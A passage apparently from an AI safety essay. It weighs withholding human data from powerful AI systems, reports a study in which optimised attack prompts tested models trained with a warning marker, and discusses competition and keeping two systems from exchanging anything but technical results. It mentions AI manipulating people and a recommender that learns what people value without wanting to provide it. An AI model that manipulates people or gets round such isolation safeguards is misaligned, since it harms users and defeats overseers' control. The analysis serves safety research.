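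The ranking changed when the researchers used SafeBeam, a method that discards possible continuations the model itself associates with a warning marker. Models trained with the marker from the beginning then did best, apparently because they had learned its meaning more reliably. However, when the researchers attacked the models with specially optimised prompts, those introduced to the marker later in training held up better, even with SafeBeam.

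These results are only weak evidence for withholding human data at first and then introducing it with careful explanation. Every model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing from the start, so none lacked a model of humans. The researchers measured whether the models went along with harmful requests, not whether they manipulated anyone. The groups were also trained on different amounts of safety material, although more of it didn't consistently make a model safer. Still, the study is a reason to test whether human data is less dangerous when it comes with explanations of how people can be misled and why misleading them is wrong.

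### Competitors and human values

A laboratory may not be able to choose when to lift the restriction. If its rivals sell unrestricted systems that keep improving, the restriction will cost it more each year, as in the example where growing costs brought the date forward from 2.2 years to 1.2. The restriction also averts less harm if customers switch to those rivals. If half of them switch to systems with the full 4% hazard rate, it averts only half as much harm, and the best time to lift it is after about ten months, even at constant cost. If two-thirds switch, the restriction is not worth starting.

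This objection is strong for a product on general sale but much weaker for a system that a laboratory uses only for its own research. The laboratory has no customers to lose, and the restriction still protects it from its own system. Competition can also force a developer to lift the restriction even when lifting it is unsafe. A developer whose other safeguards weren't ready could instead limit the system to a few narrow tasks or retire it.

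Under the 2023 proposal, a joint agreement among the builders of powerful AI would be ideal, but a single laboratory could also act alone. In the example, an agreement that stopped the cost from growing would allow one more year. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that restrictions on AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Bostrom mentions that, under an agreement, some parties may cheat, work may move to less scrupulous developers, and a brief moratorium may become permanent.

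Garrabrant's point that human values have to enter the future at some stage is an objection to withholding human data permanently. A developer who plans a temporary restriction can accept it, but it doesn't establish when the restriction should end. Restoring the data also wouldn't be enough to meet the objection, because a system can learn exactly what people value without being motivated to provide it, as Gorman and Armstrong's recommender did.

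Developers might choose never to add human data to the restricted system, because it may have become more capable and harder to understand by the end of the delay. They would keep it for proofs and engineering designs, and train a separate system on human data from the beginning, using the safeguards they had built during the delay. This would take longer and cost more than fine-tuning the old system, and developers would have to prevent the two systems from exchanging anything but technical results.
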